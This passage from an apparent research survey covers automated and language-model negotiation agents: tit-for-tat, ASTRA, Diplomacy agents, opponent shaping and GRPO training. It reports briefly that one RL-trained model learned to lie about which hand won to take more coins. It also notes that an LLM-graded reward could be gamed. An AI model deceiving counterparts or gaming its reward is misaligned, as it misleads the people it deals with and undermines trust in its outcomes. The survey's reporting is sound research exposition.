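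GPT-4o-mini gained little even from knowing the counterpart's type, so its main problem was using the information. The stronger models' results could mean that their own estimates were already good enough for the choices they faced, or that they could not bargain effectively with a list of probabilities. If the second explanation is right, a developer would do better to pass the estimate to a program that calculates offers, as the language-model agent ASTRA does with the priorities it infers.

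## Choosing offers by reciprocity

Knowing what a counterpart wants helps an agent decide which items to give up, but not how much to give up or when. An agent can base those decisions on the counterpart's behavior by following tit-for-tat, a rule from a much simpler game than bargaining. It concedes when the counterpart concedes and takes a harder line when the counterpart does.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to bargaining

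In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) attribute tit-for-tat's robustness mainly to three features: it never defects first, it retaliates when the other player defects, and it forgives after one act of retaliation.

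Players in this game can see whether the other cooperated, but a bargainer often can't, because when the talks cover several issues, what one side gives up can differ from what the other gains. Suppose an agent in the campsite game values food, water and firewood at 5, 4 and 3 points a package, and its counterpart values them at 3, 4 and 5. The table shows how four changes to the counterpart's request would affect each side's score.

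| Change in the counterpart's request | Agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One less food | +5 | −3 |
| One less firewood | +3 | −5 |
| One less food, one more water | +1 | +1 |
| One less water, one more food | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the counterpart helps the agent without sacrificing anything, while in the fourth it makes a sacrifice that also hurts the agent. A counterpart that wrongly thinks the agent wants water most might intend the swap in the fourth row as a concession, but an agent that looks only at its own score would retaliate.

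The two games also differ in when players score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earn points every round, so a player who loses a few by retaliating can win them back if the other starts to cooperate. In a negotiation, players score only once, at the end, so retaliation is useful only if the counterpart improves its offer before someone walks out or time runs out.

### Measuring and repaying a concession

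Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker entered the Nice Tit for Tat Agent in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The agent could measure the counterpart's concession by what the counterpart gave up or what the agent gained, and its own concession in return by either side's utility, which makes four combinations. They chose to use the agent's own utility for both because it is known for certain. The other three combinations rely on an opponent model, which may be wrong.

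The simplest version of this rule concedes too much. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the agent starts by asking for 1, and the counterpart starts by offering it 0. If the agent matches the counterpart's concessions, they meet at a deal worth 0.5 to the agent. Many negotiations in the competition had deals worth far more than that to both sides.

The agent therefore estimates where Nash's solution lies and aims for it. If that deal is worth 0.8 to the agent and the counterpart's offers have risen from 0 to 0.56, the counterpart has come 70% of the way, so the agent also moves 70% of the way, from 1 down to 0.86. It then uses its opponent model to choose, among the deals worth about 0.86 to itself, the one the counterpart should like best. A bad opponent model can therefore distort both the target and the choice of offer, but the agent doesn't use the model to decide whether the counterpart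 has been nice.

The agent accepts the counterpart's offer if that offer is worth more to it than the one it is about to make. When time is short and there is still a gap between the two sides' offers, it waits for an offer that it doesn't expect the counterpart to improve on in the time left.

The agent reached the finals but not the top places. It was the only agent in the tournament that matched its opponent's behaviour, so it was tough with stubborn opponents and generous to those that conceded easily. Baarslag and colleagues suggest this generosity held it back, because other agents took more from the easy opponents. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, an analysis of the same competition, also found that the most adaptive strategies held up well against different opponents but didn't necessarily win.

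Matching concessions is also of little use against an opponent that never concedes. *Towards a Quantitative Concession Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* describes how one concession can prompt another and start a series of them, and how a take-it-or-leave-it opponent easily frustrates this process.

### How ASTRA builds an offer

*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays the campsite game by combining tit-for-tat with a language model and a solver, a program that finds the best option under a set of constraints. The team designed the agent around principles of good bargaining because they think human data would pass on people's bounded rationality. (A different team used an expert to correct an agreeable practice partner.)

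In the first stage, the agent judges how fair the counterpart has been and whether its stance has changed, for example from generous to greedy. The agent uses these judgements to choose two numbers, a weight called λ and a cap on its own score.

In the second stage, the solver works out offers by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits. Here it maximises

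agent's points + *w* × counterpart's estimated points

subject to the cap. The number *w* depends on λ. It is 0 when λ is 1, so only the agent's points count, and it rises to 1 as λ falls to 0. Even at λ = 0, then, the formula doesn't favour the counterpart. It counts a point for either side equally.

In the third stage, the agent chooses among several candidate offers. It rates each one on how likely the counterpart is to accept it and how well it fits the agent's tactics at that point in the talks. Separate rules determine when the agent accepts the counterpart's offer and when it walks away.

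The campsite game has only 64 possible divisions, so a computer could check them all. A solver is more useful in a negotiation with many issues, where there are too many possible deals to list.

### A worked example

If the agent and counterpart in the table above divide three packages of each good, and the agent's score is capped at 27 points, two divisions give the agent exactly 27. If it keeps all the food and water and gives away the firewood, the counterpart gets 15 points. If it keeps all the firewood and gives away one package each of food and water, the counterpart gets 7.

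At λ = 1, the solver scores both divisions equally because it ignores the counterpart's points. It might return the second, which gives the counterpart 8 fewer points and the agent no more. At any lower λ, the counterpart's points count, so the solver never picks the second division. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore set λ slightly below 1, since it gives up no points by making the offer that is better for the counterpart, and that offer is more likely to be accepted.

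At exactly λ = 0, a different tie appears. Four divisions have the highest joint value, 42 points:

| Agent gives away | Agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| All the firewood | 27 | 15 |
| All the firewood and one water | 23 | 19 |
| All the firewood and two water | 19 | 23 |
| All the firewood and all the water | 15 | 27 |

Both sides value water equally, so moving it from one to the other doesn't change their combined points. Even at the setting that gives the counterpart's interests the most weight, the solver could still propose an offer worth 27 points to itself.

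In this example, the agent's concessions come mostly from lowering the cap. Without the cap, the agent would demand everything while *w* was below 0.6, then give up all the firewood at once when *w* passed 0.6. It would give up no water until *w* reached 1, and then only because of the tie. Lowering the cap from 36 to 33, 30 and 27 lets the agent give up the firewood one package at a time. A cap of 23 makes it give up a package of water as well, at any λ between 0 and 1. An agent that changed only λ in response to its counterpart would often repeat its previous offer or make a sudden large concession.

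The example also assumes that the agent has the counterpart's priorities right. If the agent wrongly estimates that the counterpart values food most and firewood least, as it does itself, it will calculate that both 27-point divisions leave the counterpart 9 points. The solver then can't distinguish the offer really worth 15 points to the counterpart from the one worth 7, whatever the value of λ.

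### Better deals, more failures

Kwon and colleagues tested the agent in simulated negotiations with and without the ASTRA module. The counterpart's scores below equal the joint value minus the agent's score.

| Measure | With ASTRA | Without ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score on deals | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Agent's score over all talks | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Counterpart's score over all talks | 13.0 | 16.4 |
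| Joint value over all talks | 34.2 | 36.5 |
| Walk-aways | 16% | 4% |

The module adds 3.56 points to the agent's score on completed deals. It adds only 1.10 over all talks, because the agent or its counterpart walks away four times as often. The averages imply that each side got about 5 points when talks failed, the same as in CaSiNo. If both sides had earned zero points from failed talks and everyone had behaved the same, the module's advantage over all talks would have been half a point.

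The counterpart lost about three points for each point the agent gained. A baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning reached a joint value of 37.9, higher than either version of the language-model agent. In these simulations, ASTRA gained slightly more for its own side but lowered the pair's joint value, although Kwon and colleagues present it as a way to balance self-interest and cooperation.

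In talks that ended in agreement, joint value averaged 38.8 with ASTRA, compared with 37.6 without it and 37.9 for the reinforcement-learning baseline. The solver seems to have found somewhat better trades, as it was designed to do, but the walk-aways more than cancelled the benefit. If ASTRA had made the same deals but failed to reach agreement in only 4% of talks, its joint value over all talks would have been about 37.6.

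Against a greedy partner, 85% of ASTRA's talks failed. It got 5 points from each failed talk, so its average was at most 9.7 points, even if it won all 36 points in every successful one. An agent that could have settled for 10 points each time would have done better. Refusing to reward greed may still make sense for a client who will meet the same counterpart again, or whose future counterparts will know its reputation.

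Kwon and colleagues also had human experts rate the agent's individual replies, but the experts never bargained with it. Their ratings can show whether a reply looks sensible, but not whether a person would concede after a series of such replies or get annoyed and leave, as many people did with the tough agents trained on DealOrNoDeal.

The simulation results above come from the first version of the paper, released in March 2025. In the final version, published that November, Kwon and colleagues keep the three stages and put more emphasis on ASTRA as a coach that recommends and explains offers to human negotiators. The expert ratings are more relevant to this use than the simulation results, since a person would read each suggestion before deciding whether to send it.

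### Can a language model make the trades itself?

ASTRA needs a solver only if language models are bad at turning knowledge of a counterpart into good offers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this ability in negotiations over a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. Qwen3-235B played both sides. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

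The models understood the lists and, in their written reasoning, often identified the other side's main priorities correctly and early on. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719 (0 is no deal and 1 is the ideal outcome), while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller used the information to please the buyer and asked for little in return.

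Sellers gave in on other terms even without a list. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the type of car, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave in on the type of car or the interior got about the same price as sellers that got their preferred option. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. This resembles anchoring in people, though limited time or attention can't explain it in the models.

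Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan a trade before each offer by naming something to give up and something to demand in return. This simplest form of reciprocity didn't help. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the deals were about as far from Pareto-efficient with the plans as without them, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. With 100 negotiations in each group, that rise could be due to chance.

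In talks that ended in a deal, the seller's average rose slightly with the plans, from 0.440 to 0.463. When failed talks are counted as 0, the seller's average fell slightly, from 0.383 to 0.370, and the buyer's fell from 0.631 to 0.557. Almost any deal in this game was better than none for both sides, so the extra failures left both sides worse off.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models can describe a trade but can't coordinate trades over several turns. In one example, the buyer proposed a sensible exchange and the seller replied with another that interfered with it. A solver can guarantee that each offer gives up what matters least to the agent relative to its value for the counterpart, if the estimates are right, but it plans only the current offer. ASTRA still relies on a language model's reading of the counterpart to decide how tough to be next, and its high failure rate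 suggests that this is the harder part of the problem.

### Giving a language model a choice of tactics

In *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)*, Kitashima, Higa and Fujita give a language model a tool with five ready-made strategies. Three concede on a timetable, at different speeds, and two are versions of tit-for-tat that look back one or two steps. The model must consult the tool at least once every turn and can switch strategies at any time. It then decides whether to accept or what to offer.

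The researchers tested the model o4-mini, with and without the tool, in an energy negotiation with six issues and 15,625 possible deals. It faced each of nine programs ten times, and several of the programs were past entrants in the automated negotiation competition. Each side had up to 80 turns. The tool raised the model's average utility from 0.542 to 0.628, and with the tool it reached a deal in every negotiation.

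About three-quarters of the improvement came from three opponents. Against the competition program AgentGG, for example, the model's utility rose from 0.376 to 0.628. Those negotiations also varied much less in length, which suggests that the model had sometimes conceded too early and sometimes held out too long. Against HardHeaded, the stubborn winner of the 2011 competition, its utility rose only from 0.187 to 0.233.

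The comparison doesn't show how much tit-for-tat contributed, because the model could mix it freely with the other strategies. Five of the nine opponents used the same kinds of strategy as the tool, which may have made them easier to handle. The tool also didn't make up for a weaker model, since GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.422 with it, less than o4-mini without it.

Still, Kitashima and colleagues' energy agent avoided the trade-off seen in ASTRA, earning more without failing to reach deals. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the energy agent had dozens of turns to concede and its opponents were programs that exchange bids and can't be offended by a message.

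*A Dual-Mind Framework for Strategic and Expressive Negotiation Agent* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has no reciprocity rule. The agent learns its strategy through tree search, which explores different ways the negotiation could continue, and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Such an agent could learn to repay concessions only when doing so leads to a better result. But what it learns depends on how its training counterparts respond, whereas an agent can use tit-for-tat with a stranger from the first offer.

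## Training for counterparts the agent has never met

A developer chooses an agent's practice partners but usually can't choose who it will bargain with afterwards. In chess this hardly matters, because a good enough strategy works against everyone. But in bargaining, two agents can each learn the best reply to its own practice partner and then both get nothing when they bargain with each other.

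### Why good strategies clash

In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against any opponent, and self-play can find one with enough computing power.

Suppose two players divide ten points by naming their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Demanding 5 each is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. For the same reasons, 7 and 3 is also an equilibrium. An agent trained with a partner that always demanded 3 will have learned to demand 7, the best demand against that partner. When two such agents meet, their demands add up to 14 and both score 0. Two agents that had learned to demand 3 would reach a deal but leave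 4 points unclaimed.

An even split is probably the obvious solution in this game, but it is less obvious when the two sides' positions differ. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe a game in which the players get 4 and 1 points if both choose one option, 2 each if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. The 4–1 outcome has the highest total, while 2–2 is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between these outcomes gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Two companies could each train an agent on a different but defensible idea of fairness and find that the agents can't agree.

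Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that can switch between several such principles, and these cooperated significantly more. However, a counterpart can take advantage of an agent that adopts others' ideas of fairness.

The clearest evidence that trained agents clash comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players need allies, and all reveal their moves at once. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on the version without messages. In a two-player, zero-sum variant, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%.

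With seven players, the average score is 14.3%. One DORA scored 11% among six copies of an agent built on human games, and one copy of that agent scored 1.1% among six DORAs. A second DORA, trained by the same method from a different random start, scored 3.2% among six copies of the first, and the first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the ally's attack, so allies with different habits are little use to each other.

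### A growing population of partners

An agent could practise with many kinds of partner and work out during the negotiation which kind it is facing. Chawla and colleagues tried something similar, but learning became unstable when the partner changed. Li, Lanctot and colleagues avoid this by training one agent at a time against partners that have stopped learning (*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

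The training method, policy-space response oracles, starts with a single strategy for each side, such as moving at random. The program has the strategies play one another and records their average scores. A rule then uses these scores to set how often each strategy is used as a practice partner. A new agent trains against partners drawn in those proportions and joins the population of strategies, and the cycle repeats. Over time, the population includes agents that exploit naive strategies, agents that exploit those agents, and so on. Li and colleagues compared 16 rules for choosing the mixture of partners, including one that picks the mixture with the largest product of gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

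The agent searches ahead before each move. It samples a guess about the counterpart's values from a neural network and a guess about which strategy in the population the counterpart is using, then simulates how the talks might continue. It repeats this many times and makes the move it tried most often in the search. As the talks go on, the agent updates its guess about the strategy by Bayes' rule, much as QOAgent did with its short list of counterpart types.

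The researchers tested this on a version of DealOrNoDeal in which players could only exchange proposed divisions, for up to ten turns. They used no human negotiations in training. They chose four agents with different styles from more than 100 and added a fifth trained by ordinary self-play. Then 129 people played 547 games against the five agents and were paid for each point they scored.

| Agent | What its search maximised | Agent's score | Person's score | Average of the two |
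|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No search | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | Own points, less a penalty for inequality | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | Own points | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | Product of both scores | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | Product of both scores | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

People who played each other averaged 6.93 and reached a deal in all but one of 483 games. The fair agent and its human counterparts came close to that average, which is impressive for an agent that had never seen a person negotiate, but the people got most of the benefit.

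The self-play agent scored highest for itself. Its lead over the fair agent could be due to chance, but it beat the second competitive agent, whose search also aimed only at its own points, by almost a point, a little over twice the standard error. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that practising with a population helps an agent win more points from people. The better joint results may come from searching for a high product of scores, and the researchers didn't test a self-play agent with that goal. They had also picked the self-play agent partly for its good joint results, and its language couldn't drift because there was no conversation.

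Researchers are now adapting the method to language models. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model generates the strategies as readable code.

### Staying close to human play

If the strangers are people, records of human play can show which of the many equilibria they are likely to expect. The agent can then pursue its own score while paying a price for unusual behaviour. It maximises

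expected utility − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the agent's probability distribution over its possible moves, and τ is the distribution from a model trained to imitate people. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/τ) over the moves the agent makes. It is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the human model and large when the agent favours moves that people rarely make. At λ = 0 the agent optimises only its score, and at a very high λ it copies people.

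For a single decision with known utilities, the best probabilities have a simple form:

π(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(utility / λ)

If the human model considered all moves equally likely, this would be the logit rule with β = 1/λ.

Suppose people in the ten-point game demand 5 points 80% of the time, 7 points 15% of the time and 3 points 5% of the time. The table shows how an agent that models people this way would respond to two practice partners whose demands it can predict.

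| λ | Demands 3 from a partner that demands 7 | Demands 5 from a partner that demands 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 51% | 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% |

At λ = 1, a partner that insists on 7 gets it only about half the time and averages 3.6 points, so it would do better to demand 5. The penalty therefore makes the 7–3 split hard to sustain in training but barely affects the even split. If people had favoured 7–3, the penalty would have pushed the agent towards that instead.

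This is why an agent that deals with people can benefit from copying some of their biases. Suppose people follow a habit 90% of the time. If the habit doesn't lower the agent's score, the agent also follows it 90% of the time. If it lowers the score by one point and λ is 0.2, the agent follows it only 6% of the time. Sellers on eBay respond to midpoint offers, so an agent gains by knowing that convention, even if it is arbitrary. Accepting a bad offer to save effort lowers the agent's score a lot, so the same formula mostly removes that habit.

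The penalty also discourages good moves that people rarely think of. If people make a move 1% of the time and it earns one point more than the alternative, the agent will choose it 60% of the time at λ = 0.2 but under 3% of the time at λ = 1. An agent trained with λ set too high will have most of the faults of its data.

### What happened in Diplomacy

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how DORA's developers and others used this penalty to train a new agent, Diplodocus. Each player in its simulated games draws a random value of λ, and the higher the value, the more the player follows habit rather than calculation. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ but expects the other players' values to vary.

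The researchers entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The last column shows how the agents did in games against a mixture of other programs.

| Agent | Training | Score with people | Score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 28% |
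| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation model | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest averages of any player with more than two games. In games with people, the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is convincing but its lead over BRBot isn't. In games with other programs, the standard errors are about one point, and BRBot is clearly behind Diplodocus.

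BRBot resembles the early DealOrNoDeal agents that practised against a frozen imitation model. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, people are less likely than such a model to make very bad moves, so an agent fitted closely to the model's play relies on mistakes that people won't often make. Bob's readiness to accept worthless books caused the same problem.

Cicero, a later agent from the same company, Meta, could also negotiate in words. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained its imitation models on 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. When a player promises a move, the model of human play gives that move a higher probability. The planner also considers whether the player would gain by doing something else, so Cicero's prediction doesn't rest on the promise alone. Cicero plans moves for itself and the person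 it is writing to, and then a language model writes a message that fits the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told they were playing an AI. It scored 25.8% on average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its opponents averaged 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's own score because the seven players' scores in each game sum to 100%.

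When planning, Cicero evaluated messages only by how they affected the current turn's moves, so it didn't account for the damage they might do to a relationship later. Diplomacy also differs from most bargaining because a player whose offer is refused can turn to five other people, whereas a supplier and a buyer who fall out may both lose the deal. The results show that the penalty helps an agent fit in with human allies, which isn't quite the same as getting good terms from one person who can walk away.

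DORA dates from 2021, and Diplodocus, BRBot and Cicero from 2022. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same penalty to Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy.

### Taking the counterpart's learning into account

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the counterpart as part of the environment. If the counterpart is also learning, each of the agent's moves influences what it learns, and ordinary training ignores this important effect. For example, an agent that responds to greedy demands with concessions will face more of them. Methods that account for this effect are called opponent shaping.

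LOLA, published in 2018, simulated the counterpart's next learning step and learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, achieved a similar effect with much less computation. They assume that the counterpart tries to maximise its own score and chooses moves by the logit rule.

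Their method changes only the number that tells the agent how strongly to reinforce a move. In ordinary training, this is the move's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than the agent's average prospects at that point. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

*A*(t) + βγ × *S*(t) × *B*(t)

*A* is the agent's advantage and *B* is the counterpart's. *S* is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less.

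Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent now makes a generous move, by which it loses 1 and its counterpart gains 3. If there was one earlier round and it went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, then *S* is 1.8 and the total is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so training makes the generous move more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86 and training makes the move less likely. The agent learns to be kind after good treatment and harsh after bad treatment, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its behaviour came close to tit-for-tat.

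### Language models that learn to be greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first tested whether language models need this help. When ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each model for its own score, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games the researchers tried. This happened even though developers had already trained the models on a great deal of text about cooperation and taught them to behave well.

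In Trust-and-Split, the game with conversation, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

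If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins a round, worth 27.5 points on average. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50 points. After ordinary training, the models truthfully told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway.

The table compares these greedy agents with cooperative ones, which trained on the sum of both scores, and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment.

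| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment achieves less joint value than two cooperative agents do, but greedy agents gain very little from negotiating with it. It also takes some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

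Piche and colleagues then trained new agents with ordinary reinforcement learning against fixed opponents. A much smaller model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort, learned to take a growing share of the coins, sometimes by misstating which hand won. An agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

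The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced a greedy agent. All three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down and the model wrote malformed text, though the settings hadn't been adjusted for it. Training also requires both sides' rewards, which are available in a simulation, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

Opponent shaping can also serve purely selfish ends. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models steered opponents that were still learning towards outcomes that favoured the models themselves in some games and benefited both sides in others.

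### Variety may be enough

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any special formula. The agents played half their games with another learner and half with simple partners that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities. They did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out over the 100 rounds and adapt.

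An agent that adapts can be pressured. When the researchers froze one such agent and trained another against it, the second learned to push the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to do this trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. If the researchers removed the simple partners, the agents learned to defect. They also defected if told at the start whom they were playing, because they then had no need to learn from the other's behaviour.

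This seems to conflict with a result from Piche and colleagues, whose agents practised against stored earlier versions of themselves. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents still ended up greedy in every run. A likely explanation is that earlier versions of one agent are too similar, whereas random partners include some that reward cooperation and some that don't. The games and models also differ, so it is unclear whether variety alone would work for language models that bargain in words.

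### What each method assumes about the stranger

A stranger might demand 7 points in every round of the ten-point game. An agent trained with a population will recognise this behaviour if some member of the population does the same, and will then accept the remaining 3 points. That is its best reply, but it also rewards the stranger for being stubborn. If no member of the population behaves like the stranger, an agent using Bayes' rule will still settle on the closest match, possibly with great confidence.

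An agent that stays close to human play relies on the assumption that a stranger has roughly the same habits as the people in its records, so it will hold out for 5 more often if those people usually do. The assumption is good for a popular board game with 125,000 recorded games but weak for supply contracts, where records are scarce and the counterpart may be a program.

Advantage Alignment requires a stranger who wants points and responds to how it is treated, and later rounds in which good behaviour can be rewarded. The stranger doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular. Refusing the 3 points makes sense if the stranger will come down to 5 next time. In a single negotiation scored once at the end, or with a stranger who never changes, refusing loses the agent those 3 points.

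For an agent that will bargain with people, penalizing departures from human play has the best support, because Diplodocus and Cicero did well against dozens of strangers. Li and colleagues' fair agent did well for the people it bargained with but not especially well for itself. Advantage Alignment and Weis and colleagues' mixed partners were tested only with programs, so those results are better evidence about deals between agents than about deals with people.

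## Reinforcement learning for language-model negotiators

The Diplomacy agents could stay close to human habits because their developers had more than 100,000 recorded games. Few companies have comparable records of their own negotiations. In 2026 several teams instead had language models haggle over prices thousands of times and rewarded them for the money they made or saved. Two of the agents became much tougher bargainers, while two others ended up close to where they had started.

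### A score that needs no judge

In price haggling, a program can calculate the reward for reinforcement learning. Researchers set a private limit for each side, so they know the surplus, and the agreed price determines how the two sides divide it.

The program also has to determine what the two sides agreed. A remark like "I could maybe do $80" might be an offer or only a hint. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their models separate commands for sending a message, making an offer, answering one and quitting. A model can write anything in its messages, but only the other commands bind it. Researchers call a score a verifiable reward when a program can check it this way.

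Some kinds of negotiation have no formula for scoring the outcome. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models to settle disagreements between people with different values. Another language model grades each settlement from 0 to 5, and failed talks get 0. A model trained this way might learn to get higher grades without reaching better settlements. A reward based on price avoids that risk, but it doesn't measure anything else, such as whether the agent told the truth.

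### Comparing attempts at the same deal

When Lewis and colleagues trained their agent in 2017, they compared each score with a running average over earlier dialogues. This is a crude comparison because some negotiations are easier than others. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model negotiate several times over the same item with the same limits, and compares those attempts only with one another. If *R* is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

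*A* = (*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes four attempts to sell a bicycle. The seller will accept no less than $60, and the buyer will pay no more than $100. The model's reward is the share of the $40 surplus that it captures.

| Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $90 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Deal at $80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Deal at $70 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
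| No deal | 0 | −1.34 |

Training makes the model's words in the top two attempts more likely and its words in the bottom two less likely. The words that led to the $70 deal become less likely even though the deal made money, because the model did better in other attempts.

If the other three attempts had all failed, the same $70 deal would have had an advantage of +1.73. A $61 deal would have had almost the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. So while most attempts fail, the model mainly learns to close a deal at any price. The price starts to matter once several attempts in a group succeed. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that item.

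GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, much like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play.

### Holding out, then closing

Bergemann and colleagues trained the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained both models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's turns in negotiations with itself. They then used GRPO, with eight attempts per item, to train the models as they bargained as buyer or seller against a fixed copy of GPT-4.1.

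The researchers tested the original models and the models after each training stage against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which the Qwen models hadn't negotiated with in training. Each test had 400 negotiations in which a deal was possible and 400 in which it wasn't. The table covers the negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a deal was possible. Each cell shows results for the original model, then after imitation, then after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the other two, so failed negotiations count as zero.

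| Model and role | Agreement rate | Surplus share on deals | Surplus share over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. The 8B seller's share of the surplus rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, and the 14B seller's agreement rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The pattern was the same with o3-mini, where the 8B seller's share rose from 24.8% to 64.8% after imitation and fell to 26.1% after reinforcement learning. The 8B buyer was an exception because imitation raised both its share and its agreement rate. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this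 buyer had been so weak that imitation mostly taught it to bargain coherently.

Imitation also helped the buyers with cheap items, where the zone of possible agreement tends to be narrow. In the 20% of negotiations with the lowest buyer limits, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The models seem to have learned to scale their offers to the item rather than memorise prices.

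### A reward that never favours leaving

In the reinforcement stage, the model's reward was its share of the surplus if it reached a deal and zero if it didn't. It could earn up to 1.5 more points for writing valid commands, having them run properly, and acting consistently. For example, it lost consistency points if it accepted a worse offer than one it had already rejected.

Suppose a seller with a floor of $100 gets an offer of $90. Its utility reward is zero whether it accepts or leaves. If a buyer who would pay up to $120 offers $110 instead, the seller earns 0.5 for accepting and zero for leaving. Accepting is therefore sometimes better than leaving and never worse, so the seller has no incentive to check its floor.

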